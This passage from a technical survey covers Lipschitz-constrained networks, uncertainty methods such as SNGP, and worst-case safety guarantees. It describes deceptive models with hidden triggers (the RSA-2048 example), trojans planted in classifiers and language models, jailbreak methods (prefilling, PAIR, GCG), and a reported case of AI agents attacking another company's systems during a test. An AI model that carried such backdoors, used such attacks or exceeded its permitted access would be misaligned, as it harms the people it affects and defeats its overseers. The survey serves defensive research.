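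The bound should not grow with context length, or a certificate for a paragraph would be worthless for a book. The bounds of Kim and colleagues and of Qi and colleagues both grow. The attention Newhouse and colleagues used avoids this because its norm measures a change by the largest change to any single token. With fixed weights, a weighted average of a million tokens cannot move further than the token that moves most, and the largest change in any score limits how much the weights can change, however many scores there are. This solves the length problem in principle, but only while the tokens have a size of at most 1, and the model that met this condition was the one with 21.2% accuracy.

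Training should take about as much compute as training an ordinary model. LipNeXt meets this requirement on images. For text, Newhouse and colleagues needed four times as many tokens as the fastest ordinary recipe to match its accuracy, even with a bound too loose to be useful. An older ordinary recipe for the same task took 8.9 billion tokens, three times as many as theirs, so some of the fourfold gap may reflect how much tuning the fastest recipe had received.

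Certificates must remain valid despite rounding at the low precision that large models use. Newhouse and colleagues ran their matrix multiplications in 8-bit numbers and Hu and colleagues trained in a 16-bit format, but their bounds assume exact arithmetic. Murray's certifier accounts for rounding, but it approved nothing at 16 bits. Lipschitz transformers may help because the numbers inside them are small, and smaller numbers have smaller rounding errors. In bfloat16, the format Hu and colleagues used, consecutive values differ by 1 near 160 and by 1,024 near 148,480.

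A certificate for text also needs a distance that means something to readers. Researchers can certify small classifiers against a few character edits, but Lipschitz transformers measure changes to the lists of numbers that represent tokens. In that measure, even a harmless change of wording is large. Newhouse and colleagues limit each token's list to a size of 1, and two full-sized lists at right angles are about 1.41 apart. With a Lipschitz constant of 10, a certificate that covered the replacement of one such token by the other would need a gap between the two highest scores of at least

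√2 × 10 × 1.41 ≈ 20.

The model would have to assign its first choice almost 500 million times the probability of its second. The true requirement is higher, because the output norm averages over all the scores. Ordinary text rarely justifies such certainty, since several next words are usually acceptable.

The last requirement is that the architecture perform nearly as well as ordinary models. Theory does not rule this out. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz networks with residual connections can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. To their knowledge, nobody has settled whether this holds for several outputs, which a language model needs. The proof also doesn't establish how large the network would have to be or how to train it. The measured gap in next-token accuracy is still about 18 points.

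### Training stability as a reason to adopt limits

Developers have a reason besides certification to limit a network's sensitivity, because very large training runs can become unstable. Attention scores may grow until the model's error suddenly jumps. A change to an early layer's weights changes that layer's output, and the later layers magnify the difference by up to their Lipschitz constant, the same quantity used in certification. When a network is less sensitive to its inputs, its output therefore also changes less when training updates its weights.

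Newhouse and colleagues give two examples of such limits in large-scale training. MuonClip, which Moonshot AI used to train a trillion-parameter model, directly limits the matrices that produce attention scores. QK norm rescales the lists before the layer compares them, much as LipsFormer does. Kim and colleagues saw the benefit on a small scale. At a fixed learning rate, ordinary attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while their version trained stably up to 18, the most that fitted on their hardware.

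If certifiable models were easier to train, developers might adopt them without caring about certificates, and this is the most hopeful route for the field. However, stable training needs far less than a certificate does, because it depends on typical inputs, while a certificate has to cover the worst case. The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ trained stably without layer normalisation, whereas the same network without limits on its weights failed to train. A company could therefore get the full training benefit and still have a model that nobody can certify. Newhouse and colleagues also found that the gains in training speed on small tasks faded at 145 million parameters, and they do not know whether training would stay stable at larger scales. Brau and colleagues leave open whether training needs the Lipschitz property at all.

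### Why a safer design might go unused

Suppose a developer met the first six requirements but not the last, and offered a certifiable language model noticeably weaker than its rivals. Customers choose models largely for what they can do, so they would notice the lost ability in every task. They would benefit from the certificate only if someone attacked by making small changes to an input, and an attacker who can write any prompt has little reason to do that. Much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to people who are not customers, so the price would not reflect it.

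Few companies had adopted certified image classifiers when Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023, which is some evidence that developers reason this way. But certified classifiers were much less accurate than standard ones at the time, so this does not show that companies would reject a certified model that was almost as good.

A certifiable architecture also has to catch up with ordinary transformers, which developers improve continually with software, chips and experience suited to that design. Its designers have to work out again many of the techniques that transformer developers already have. LipNeXt's gains from size show that a certifiable architecture can catch up on images, where the ordinary design has nearly reached its ceiling on the standard tests. Language models have more room left to improve, so a certifiable rival could advance steadily and still fall further behind.

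Governments could give developers a reason to use certifiable architectures by requiring certificates, as they require proof of safety for aircraft. They would first need to find a property worth certifying, and stability under small changes to lists of numbers is a poor candidate. If requiring it made models much less capable, developers would also have a strong reason to train them elsewhere.

The argument is weaker for components than for whole models. Developers already use smaller networks to screen chatbots' prompts and replies, and these networks need far less ability than the chatbots do. For this job, Lipschitz attention and shifts would only have to match other small filters, not a frontier model. A filter that was slightly less accurate on ordinary prompts but much harder to fool could still be the better choice.

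## Lipschitz constraints for recognising unfamiliar inputs

Any system in use will sooner or later receive inputs unlike its training data, even if nobody attacks it. A chatbot built to answer weather questions may get one about tax. Programs that identify bacteria from DNA constantly receive such inputs. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) notes that 60% to 80% of the sequences in real data can come from classes nobody has studied.

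When an input is unfamiliar, a system should decline to answer or at least report low confidence, but ordinary networks often answer with high confidence. Several research groups have tried to correct this by limiting how much a network stretches or shrinks the distances between inputs. If that works, Lipschitz constraints are useful even without an attacker, which would support Mangal and colleagues' claim that robustness has side benefits.

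### Confidence and distance

A classifier's earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer turns the features into scores. With two labels, a gap of s between the scores gives the leading label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 88% for a gap of 2 and 99.995% for a gap of 10. The gap grows as the features move away from the boundary between the labels, even if no training example lies in that direction. An input whose features lie far beyond those of every training picture of a dog can therefore get a higher probability for "dog" than any picture of a real dog.

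In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) ask what a classifier should predict when its training data gives no information about an input. They assume the worst case, in which the true label is whichever one makes the prediction most wrong. One measure of error is the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities. With two labels, giving one a probability of 0.9 scores 1.62 if the other is correct, while giving each a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5 either way. Equal probabilities are therefore the safest prediction for any number of labels.

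Let q be the probability that the input is familiar and K the number of labels. The best prediction for each label is then

q · (the network's probability) + (1 − q) / K.

If there are ten labels, the network gives "dog" 95%, and q is 0.6, the rule gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61, or 61%. The rule is deliberately cautious. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that favouring "truck" is still sensible when a network trained on trucks receives a picture of a pickup truck.

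The rule requires an estimate of q, which they propose to base on distance. They call a network distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty rises with the input's distance from the training data. Their definition uses the average distance to the training examples, which can be smaller where there is no data than where there is data. Suppose half the examples are at −10 on a line and half are at 10. The 2020 version averages squared distances, which gives 100 for an input at 0 and 200 for an input at 10. The output layer they use avoids this problem because it compares an input mainly with the nearest examples.

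### Feature collapse

A distance-aware last layer receives only the features from earlier layers, which may already have removed the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain that a classifier can do well on its training data while discarding much of its input. Unfamiliar inputs may then get the same features as familiar ones, which researchers call feature collapse.

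For example, suppose each input is a pair of numbers (a, b), the label depends only on a, and b is always near 0 in the training data. A network that discards b can classify every training example correctly. But it gives (1, 50) the same features as (1, 0), so no later layer can detect that (1, 50) is unfamiliar.

This network is 1-Lipschitz, because dropping b never increases a distance. An upper bound on sensitivity therefore does not prevent collapse. Preventing it requires a lower bound too. A feature map h is bi-Lipschitz if

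L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs, with L₁ greater than zero.

A detector needs the upper bound to avoid false alarms, because this bound ensures that inputs whose features are a distance D apart are themselves at least D/L₂ apart. An input whose features are far from all the training features is therefore also far from the training data. The detector needs the lower bound to avoid misses, because this bound ensures that inputs a distance D apart have features at least L₁ · D apart. An input far from the training data therefore cannot have the same features as a training example.

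Certificates against adversarial examples use only the upper bound. LipNeXt comes fairly close to having both bounds because its matrices preserve distances, but its activation takes absolute values, which maps 2 and −2 to the same number. Feature collapse is also closely related to the errors Tramèr and colleagues found in certified digit classifiers, which kept their old answer after somebody changed the digit.

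### How SNGP works

Liu and colleagues propose the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which makes one change to the hidden layers of an ordinary network and another to the output layer.

The change to the hidden layers uses the fact that many networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input and so compute h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose that g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1. If two inputs are a distance D apart, their corrections differ by at most c · D, which can offset or increase the original distance by no more than that. So

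(1 − c) · D ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c) · D.

Over N blocks, the limits become (1 − c)ᴺ and (1 + c)ᴺ. For ten blocks with c = 0.5, they are about 0.001 and 57.7. An input 20 units from every training picture is then guaranteed only to be at least 0.02 away in features, and the output layer would treat features that close as nearly identical. If the features of two inputs are 3 units apart, the inputs are guaranteed only to be at least 0.05 apart. With c = 0.1, the limits for ten blocks are 0.35 and 2.6, which are far more useful. But each block can then make only a small correction, and Liu and colleagues warn that too strict a limit pushes the network towards copying its input.

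They enforce the limit with spectral normalisation. At each training step, the program estimates the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector and, if the estimate exceeds c, scales the matrix down. The estimate comes from power iteration and can be too low, so a matrix can exceed the limit. They choose c by performance on validation data, and it need not be less than 1.

Real networks also break another of the theorem's conditions, that the list of features be as long as the input. Image classifiers usually compress pictures into much shorter lists, so they must lose some information. The 2022 paper calls strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable".

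The change to the output layer replaces it with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from an input's similarity to known examples. The similarity between two lists of features is

k = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2),

which is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1, and 0.01 at a distance of 3. With a single training example and no noise, the variance of the prediction is 1 − k². This is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. As an input's features move away from all the training examples, its scores approach zero and the variance approaches its maximum, so the prediction approaches even odds.

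An exact Gaussian process would take too much computation, because for the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 it has to invert a matrix with 2.5 billion entries. SNGP instead passes the features through 1,024 random cosine functions, which stay fixed during training. Multiplying the functions' outputs for two inputs and summing the products approximates the similarity between those inputs. SNGP then learns ordinary weights on these outputs. During the last pass through the training data, it also builds a matrix that records which combinations of outputs the examples produced, and it uses the inverse of this matrix to compute the variance for any new input.

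The program can then shrink each score according to its variance:

adjusted score = score / √(1 + (π/8) · variance).

With two labels, a score of 4 means a probability of 98%. A variance of 10 reduces the score to 1.8 and the probability to 86%. Liu and colleagues set the overall scale of the variance using a small set of familiar examples, so they do not check at this step whether the scale suits unfamiliar ones.

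SNGP runs the network only once per input. In the 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, it took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for an ordinary network and 38.10 for an ensemble that averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

### What the Lipschitz constraint adds

Liu and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. The detection figures give the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers for the networks trained on CIFAR-100, and off-topic requests for a BERT model trained to sort requests to a digital assistant into 150 kinds.

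| Network | Calibration error, corrupted CIFAR-100 | Calibration error, corrupted ImageNet | Detecting house numbers | Detecting off-topic requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.258 | 0.103 | 0.799 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.268 | 0.074 | 0.798 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian-process output only | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.835 | 0.941 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.846 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 0.146 | 0.047 | 0.812 | 0.964 |

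SNGP clearly improves on an ordinary network and matches or beats an ensemble on these measures. But on images, almost all of the gain comes from the Gaussian process output layer. Adding spectral normalisation as well changes the results by less than the variation between training runs.

Adding spectral normalisation to the Gaussian process cut the calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 0.175 to 0.090 in the 2020 paper, but only from 0.100 to 0.099 in the 2022 paper. The benefit of the Lipschitz constraint on pictures therefore seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

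Spectral normalisation did help on text. Without it, the Gaussian-process version of BERT had a calibration error of 0.075, compared with 0.024 for the ordinary network. With it, the error fell to 0.014. This was the clearest gain from the constraint, but the distance theorem's bi-Lipschitz guarantee cannot explain it because the theorem does not apply to BERT. The theorem requires each block's correction to have a Lipschitz constant below 1, and limiting the weight matrices does not ensure this for attention.

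The gains were also smaller for inputs that resembled the training data. One test measured how well networks trained on CIFAR-100 distinguished its images from those in CIFAR-10, which are also small colour photographs but show different kinds of object. SNGP scored 0.798 and the ordinary network scored 0.795.

Spectral normalisation had almost no effect on accuracy. SNGP correctly classified 76.1% of unaltered ImageNet images, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary network. Like LipsFormer, SNGP does not need bounds tight enough for a certificate.

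### DUQ, DDU and changing conditions

DUQ, by van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020), learns a centre for each class in feature space and measures an input's familiarity by the distance from its features to the nearest centre. Instead of using spectral normalisation, it adds a penalty during training whenever the length of the network's gradient differs from 1. This penalty does not guarantee that different inputs get different features. For example, a network that maps (a, b) to a has a gradient of length 1, but it gives the same features to inputs that differ only in b.

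The penalty also slows training, because the program has to differentiate the gradient itself. Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty can push the correction in a residual block towards zero. In their 2020 comparison, DUQ's calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures was 0.183, twice SNGP's.

DDU, by Mukhoti and colleagues (2021), uses spectral normalisation but keeps an ordinary output layer. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. It treats an input as unfamiliar if its features have low density under these Gaussians.

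Postels and colleagues tested whether such measures also identify a model's mistakes as conditions change. They added noise, blur and other corruptions to pictures at five levels of severity. For a more realistic test, they trained networks to label every pixel of simulated driving scenes at midday, then tested them with a lower sun and heavier rain. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one.

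| Measure of uncertainty | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network's own probabilities | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | training failed | training failed |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

DDU did worse than the ordinary network's own probabilities on all three tests, and worse than chance on the driving scenes, partly because it ignores the prediction. A picture may have typical features and still be hard to classify, such as one of a dog that looks like a cat. DDU's density was meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, and Postels and colleagues found that methods of this kind did that well. But an operator deciding whether to trust an answer needs to be warned when it may be wrong.

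SNGP beat the ordinary network on corrupted pictures but scored 0.853 against the ordinary network's 0.854 on driving scenes, although Postels and colleagues say it was consistently better. Of the methods in this family that they tested, only SNGP derives its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities.

They also varied the strength of the constraint on networks trained to read digits, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. If distance preservation caused the gains, stronger constraints should have improved the uncertainty estimates. The rank correlation between constraint strength and the quality of those estimates was 0.61 for SNGP, −0.43 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. The experiment is flawed because an upside-down 6 is a 9, so some of the "mistakes" are answers a person would give. But the result agrees with the 2022 ablation on pictures. The only method with a strong positive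 correlation, at 0.96, was MIR, which prevents collapse by training the network to reconstruct its input and does not rely on a distance.

Postels and colleagues suspect that the cause is spectral normalisation's use of ℓ2 distance, which they consider meaningless for images. Liu and colleagues assume a meaningful distance, such as similarity of meaning between sentences, and argue that a bi-Lipschitz network usually preserves such a distance. But they enforce the bound in the ℓ2 norm, which captures similarity of meaning only crudely. If the bounds are tight, distances between features will be similarly crude. Looser bounds let the network learn a better distance, but the theorem then guarantees little about it.

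*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single network. But it notes that SNGP misses one kind of uncertainty, the disagreement between networks that fit the same data equally well, which can reveal that the data does not settle the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large satellite-image models on cloudy images. A Gaussian-process output roughly halved their overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. Temperature scaling, which divides every score by one number chosen on clean images, left one model's calibration error almost unchanged (0.403, compared with 0.400 without it). Neither these methods nor ensembles fully solved the problem.

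### Certified detection

SNGP, DUQ and DDU provide no certificates. An attacker could look for a small change that makes an unfamiliar input appear familiar, and the bounds in SNGP are too loose to rule this out. Certified detection would prove that every input within ε of a rejected input is also rejected or at least given low confidence.

For a 1-Lipschitz network, part of this follows directly from the ordinary certificate. Suppose that an unfamiliar picture gets equal scores for ten labels, so each has a probability of 10%. After an ℓ2 change of size ε, no score can lead another by more than √2 · ε, so the highest probability is at most

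1 / (1 + 9 · e^(−√2 · ε)).

At the usual radius of 0.141, the limit on the network's confidence for the unfamiliar picture is 12%, so an attacker cannot make the network confident with a change of that size. However, the Lipschitz constraint also applies to familiar pictures. To give a picture of a dog 90% confidence, the network must score "dog" 4.4 higher than every other label, so its developers may have to multiply all the scores by a constant. If they multiply by 20, the limit for the unfamiliar picture rises to 86%, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

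The calculation also assumes that confidence on the unfamiliar picture was low to begin with. An upper bound does not ensure this, so training has to, for instance by including unfamiliar pictures and rewarding even odds on them. Liu and colleagues cite Meinke and Hein (2020), among others, for training classifiers towards the same combination of trust and even odds. A detector trained this way may still be confident about kinds of unfamiliar input that its developers did not include.

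A signed-distance classifier gives a more direct certificate. Its score is the distance from an input to the edge of the familiar region, positive inside and negative outside. If the score is −0.5, no change smaller than 0.5 can bring the input inside. Any other 1-Lipschitz score with the same edge gives a valid certificate, but Brau and colleagues explain that the score equals the true distance only if its gradient has length 1, the maximum a 1-Lipschitz function allows. They cite Béthune and colleagues (2023), who used such scores for one-class classification, where a network learns to recognise members of a single class.

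A network can sometimes learn to output a distance as a by-product of its training task. Brau and colleagues describe work by Lunz and others on image reconstruction, in which a 1-Lipschitz network learns to separate real images from poor reconstructions. If real images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images, the ideal network's output is the distance to that surface. A trained network only approximates this distance, and if its estimate is too low, it may accept an image that it should reject.

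These certificates guarantee that small changes to an input won't change the detector's decision, but they don't prove that the detector treats the right inputs as familiar. An attacker who can submit any picture can also look for one that the detector already wrongly treats as familiar.

### Which kinds of novelty matter for safety

Distance works best as a warning when developers can say what counts as familiar. A digital assistant with 150 functions is one example, and SNGP's score of 0.969 on off-topic requests suggests that the assistant could send most of them to a person. For a driving system, heavy rain or a low sun is a measurable departure from the training scenes. Both systems have a safe alternative when they meet something unfamiliar.

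Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. In a million inputs, it catches 950 unfamiliar ones and flags 99,900 familiar ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings are correct. An operator could lower the false-alarm rate by raising the threshold, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar inputs.

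This method is harder to apply to general-purpose language models, because their training data covers so many subjects that nearly any request resembles something in it. It would also need changes to predict the next token. The 2020 version of SNGP keeps a separate 1,024 × 1,024 matrix for each label, so Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would require about 34 billion numbers unless they shared a matrix. Even with these changes, uncertainty about the next word often means only that several words would do equally well.

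Novelty is an unreliable sign that a request is harmful. A detector might catch gibberish added to a prompt, because it is unusual by almost any measure. But an attacker who splits a harmful request into ordinary questions sends nothing unfamiliar. And most unfamiliar requests, such as questions about recent events, are harmless.

Some important changes in a model's situation also barely alter its input. For example, an AI agent might practise only on a copy of a company's database and then receive the password for the real one. The text may differ by a few characters, but a mistake now has permanent consequences. A detector should treat this as a new situation, but an upper Lipschitz bound requires nearby inputs to have nearby features. If the distance counts edited characters, the constraint that protects the detector from small attacks also makes this change harder to detect.

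## From perturbed inputs to catastrophic behaviour

A guarantee that an agent will never destroy a real database, whatever text it receives, is more useful than a guarantee that it will treat that database exactly as it treated a practice copy. Like a norm-ball certificate, the guarantee against destroying data would hold for every input in a set, but the set would be far larger than a ball, and the guarantee would rule out a harmful action instead of a change of label.

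### Replacing the ball and the label

For a classifier F and an input x, a norm-ball certificate proves that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

For an advanced system M, let X be the set of all inputs it could receive, and let C(x, y) equal 1 if responding to x with y would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The corresponding statement is

C(x, y) = 0 for every x in X and every response y that M could give to x.

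The set of inputs, X, is much harder to define because it contains every conversation, document and tool result that could reach the model, including ones about events that have not happened yet. An agent's own actions also change what it reads next. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that had attacked another company's systems during a test, a failure that cannot be described using a perturbation ball.

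A robustness certifier only compares labels, but C also requires a rule for deciding which responses are catastrophic. Carlini said he could not write a function that recognises bomb-making instructions, and the same difficulty applies to the safety specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

The last gap is that outputs are open-ended. A classifier for CIFAR-10 has ten possible answers, whereas Llama 2, with its 32,000 tokens, has more than 10²²⁵² possible replies of 500 tokens. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to probabilities that the model calculates, and these are rarely exactly zero. Strictly speaking, such a model could give almost any reply to any input, so the statement above would be false. A realistic version limits the probability instead:

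P(C(x, M(x)) = 1) ≤ δ for every x in X.

This still covers the worst input but allows a small chance δ of a catastrophic reply to it. If δ is one in a billion, a billion conversations would produce at most one catastrophe on average.

Three kinds of evidence bear on this statement. A proof covers every input in a defined set. A statistical bound covers inputs drawn from one distribution and has a small, known chance of being wrong. An estimate has no proven limit on its error.

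### Christiano's programme

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out the goal of worst-case guarantees in 2018. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits him with dividing the alignment problem into two parts. First, people find it hard to judge whether a system's actions are good. Second, even if they judge well, the system may fail catastrophically on rare occasions.

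Christiano wanted to rule out failures in which a system stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. He did not think developers could, or needed to, prevent every mistake caused by an unfamiliar situation. He saw adversarial training, verification and interpretability as possible routes to a guarantee.

In adversarial training, the adversary would search for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and Christiano worried that some would take too long to find. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a year of searching would find 23 failures. If the model then got a thousand times as much testing in the world as its developers had given it, ten more would turn up.

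Verification would avoid this problem by covering all the inputs at once, but it needs a specification and may take far too much computation. Christiano hoped that the computation would be manageable if developers trained the model to be easy to verify and chose a property it could satisfy by a wide margin, as certified training does for norm balls. He suggested using a slow but trustworthy model of a human overseer as the specification, because a proof needs the overseer only before deployment. However, verification may require evaluating the specification many more times than training does, and each evaluation takes longer with a slow model.

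He also described verification as adversarial training against a stronger adversary. Interval bound propagation, for example, is equivalent to letting an adversary set each value inside a network separately within its range, even if no real input produces that combination. If this adversary cannot cause a failure, no real input can. The extra freedom makes the proof short, but it allows failures that could never happen, so the proof may fail even when no real input causes a failure.

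Interpretability could help the adversary search inside the model. Christiano argued that this might work well for competent, harmful behaviour, because training makes a model intelligent only by improving what it does on the training data, so any part that acts intelligently must have been active there. Researchers could look for that part without finding the input that turns it to a harmful purpose. However, if developers remove every failure their tools detect, the remaining failures may be the ones their tools cannot detect.

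### Describing inputs that nobody can produce

Adversarial training cannot trigger a behaviour if the adversary cannot produce the input that causes it. Christiano imagined a deceptive model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a large number whose factors nobody has published. The factors will probably become known one day, but an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the behaviour during training.

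*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops Christiano's answer, which is to let the adversary describe an input instead of producing it. Christiano called such a description a pseudo-input, for example "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". He required that the adversary could easily find a pseudo-input on which the model misbehaves, if one exists, and that a good model could easily avoid misbehaving on any pseudo-input. The second condition excludes descriptions such as "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", since any model would misbehave on that.

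Hubinger proposes training against an estimate of the risk. For each description α that the adversary suggests, an overseer estimates

P(α is true of an input in deployment) × P(M acts unacceptably, given that α is true),

and the training penalty is the largest of these products. If there is a 1% chance that the factors appear in the model's input, and a 90% chance that it would then misbehave, this description contributes 0.9%. Descriptions of situations that will almost never arise contribute very little, so nobody has to ban them by hand.

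Hubinger uses "unacceptable" in Christiano's sense, which sets two conditions on what counts as acceptable behaviour. Developers should be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make training much harder. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable, so acceptable behaviour may be easier to learn than full competence.

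Hubinger's penalty is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on the overseer. The overseer has to judge both probabilities, and it cannot measure the second by experiment when nobody can produce the input. He proposes an overseer that is built from the model itself but is more capable, with people involved at least at the start. A deceptive model might mislead this overseer. One of his safeguards is to use an earlier version of the model that people already trust and to search the training history for the point at which a problem appeared. The approach would still depend on tools that can inspect the model's internals and that the model cannot fool.

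### Norm balls inside the model

Adversaries can also be given more freedom by letting them change the numbers inside a network, called activations, instead of the input. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, discussed this idea, and Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested it. They split a model into early layers f and later layers g and trained it to solve

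min over weights of the sum of max loss(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct output for x and the sum runs over the training examples. At each step, a program runs x through the early layers and uses gradients to find the change δ that does most damage in the later ones. It then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. Tokens can't change by a small amount, but activations can, so the norm ball reappears inside a language model.

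Casper and colleagues perturb a model's activations in the hope of setting off harmful behaviour whose trigger nobody knows. They think this could work because a model represents concepts more abstractly in its later layers than in its input. Their purpose differs from that of ordinary robustness research, since they do not expect an attacker to reach the activations.

They tested this with trojans, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In one experiment, they planted eight trojans in an ImageNet classifier, trained it on clean pictures, and also tested it on 18 kinds of attack it had not been trained against. They scored each method by the area under the curve of its best trade-offs between accuracy on clean pictures and robustness. Latent adversarial training gave a 68% greater improvement than ordinary adversarial training, both for the new attacks and trojans triggered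 by a patch in the picture. For trojans triggered by natural features, the difference was 1.5%.

The results for text were less consistent. Latent adversarial training gained about 1% over ordinary adversarial training on recognising descriptions of injury. Casper and colleagues found that in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, latent adversarial training removed trojans better with one collection of conversations, while ordinary adversarial training did better with another. In some runs, either kind of training entrenched a trojan, and a developer who did not know about the trojan would not have noticed.

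Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, trained models to refuse while an adversary pushed them towards a particular harmful answer, rather than merely raising their error. They perturbed four layers, each with its own ℓ2 limit. The table gives results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. PAIR uses another chatbot to rewrite the request, and GCG searches for a string of gibberish to add to the request. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

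| Llama 3 8B | Prefilling succeeds | PAIR succeeds | GCG succeeds | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 8.9% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| More refusal training | 13.5% | 14.3% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with perturbed word vectors and activations | 6.8% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

The training took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. An earlier defence that trained Llama 2 against GCG took more than 6,500 times as much. The last row combines two kinds of perturbation, so it does not show how much perturbing the activations contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the attacks their automatic grader counted as successes may have failed. They still found by hand some prompts that got round the training.

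By 2026, other researchers were using the method as a standard baseline for their own defences. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses it with a radius of 6.0 at four layers, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a radius of 2.0 at four layers of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims to reduce the computation. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) perturbs a model's activations while the model responds to statements about personality.

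None of this produces a certificate. The program searches for the worst δ with a limited number of gradient steps (16 in one of the 2026 papers and 8 in the other), and failing to find a harmful δ does not prove that none exists. Current certifiers could not provide that proof for large models. The transformer by Newhouse and colleagues that matched ordinary accuracy had a proven Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, far too large to certify a radius of 2 or 6.

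Even a proof for the whole ball would cover only inputs whose activations lie within ε of those of a checked example. A reworded request may have activations far outside the ball. Casper and colleagues say that the size of the perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way, and nobody has a method for listing the prompts that a radius of 6.0 covers.

A proof could work if it covered all the activations that real inputs can produce. Let S be a set that contains f(x) for every input x in X. If the later layers g never produce a catastrophic output from any activation in S, the model is safe on all of X. As in bound propagation, this requirement is stronger than necessary, because S may include activations that no real input produces. Small balls around training examples do not form such a set. A set guaranteed to contain every f(x) might be so large that it also included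 activations that lead to catastrophic outputs but that no input could produce.

### Training a filter against people

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) tested the programme without norm balls. The stand-in for avoiding catastrophe was a harmless task. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a separate classifier with 304 million parameters was meant to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. An injury that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophic failure. Contractors decided what counted as an injury, so no one had to write a formal definition.

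The attackers could write any text they liked. Contractors wrote sentences describing injuries that the classifier accepted, and GPT-3 paraphrased them to produce more. In a later round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the classifier after each round.

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
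|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in random samples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The random samples came from 100,033 new story continuations, of which 2,447 contained injuries. On these samples, the original classifier already performed very well, and adversarial training did not improve its results. But contractors needed only 13 minutes to find an input that fooled the original classifier, and adversarial training doubled that time. A low failure rate on ordinary inputs therefore gives little information about the worst case, and adversarial training can improve worst-case performance without changing that rate.

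The classifier was reliable partly because Ziegler and colleagues made it so cautious that it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This barely affected the quality of the stories, because the generator could try again. People preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one in 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss. Ziegler and colleagues say this may not hold for other tasks. A chatbot can try another reply, but an agent that has to act may not have a harmless alternative.

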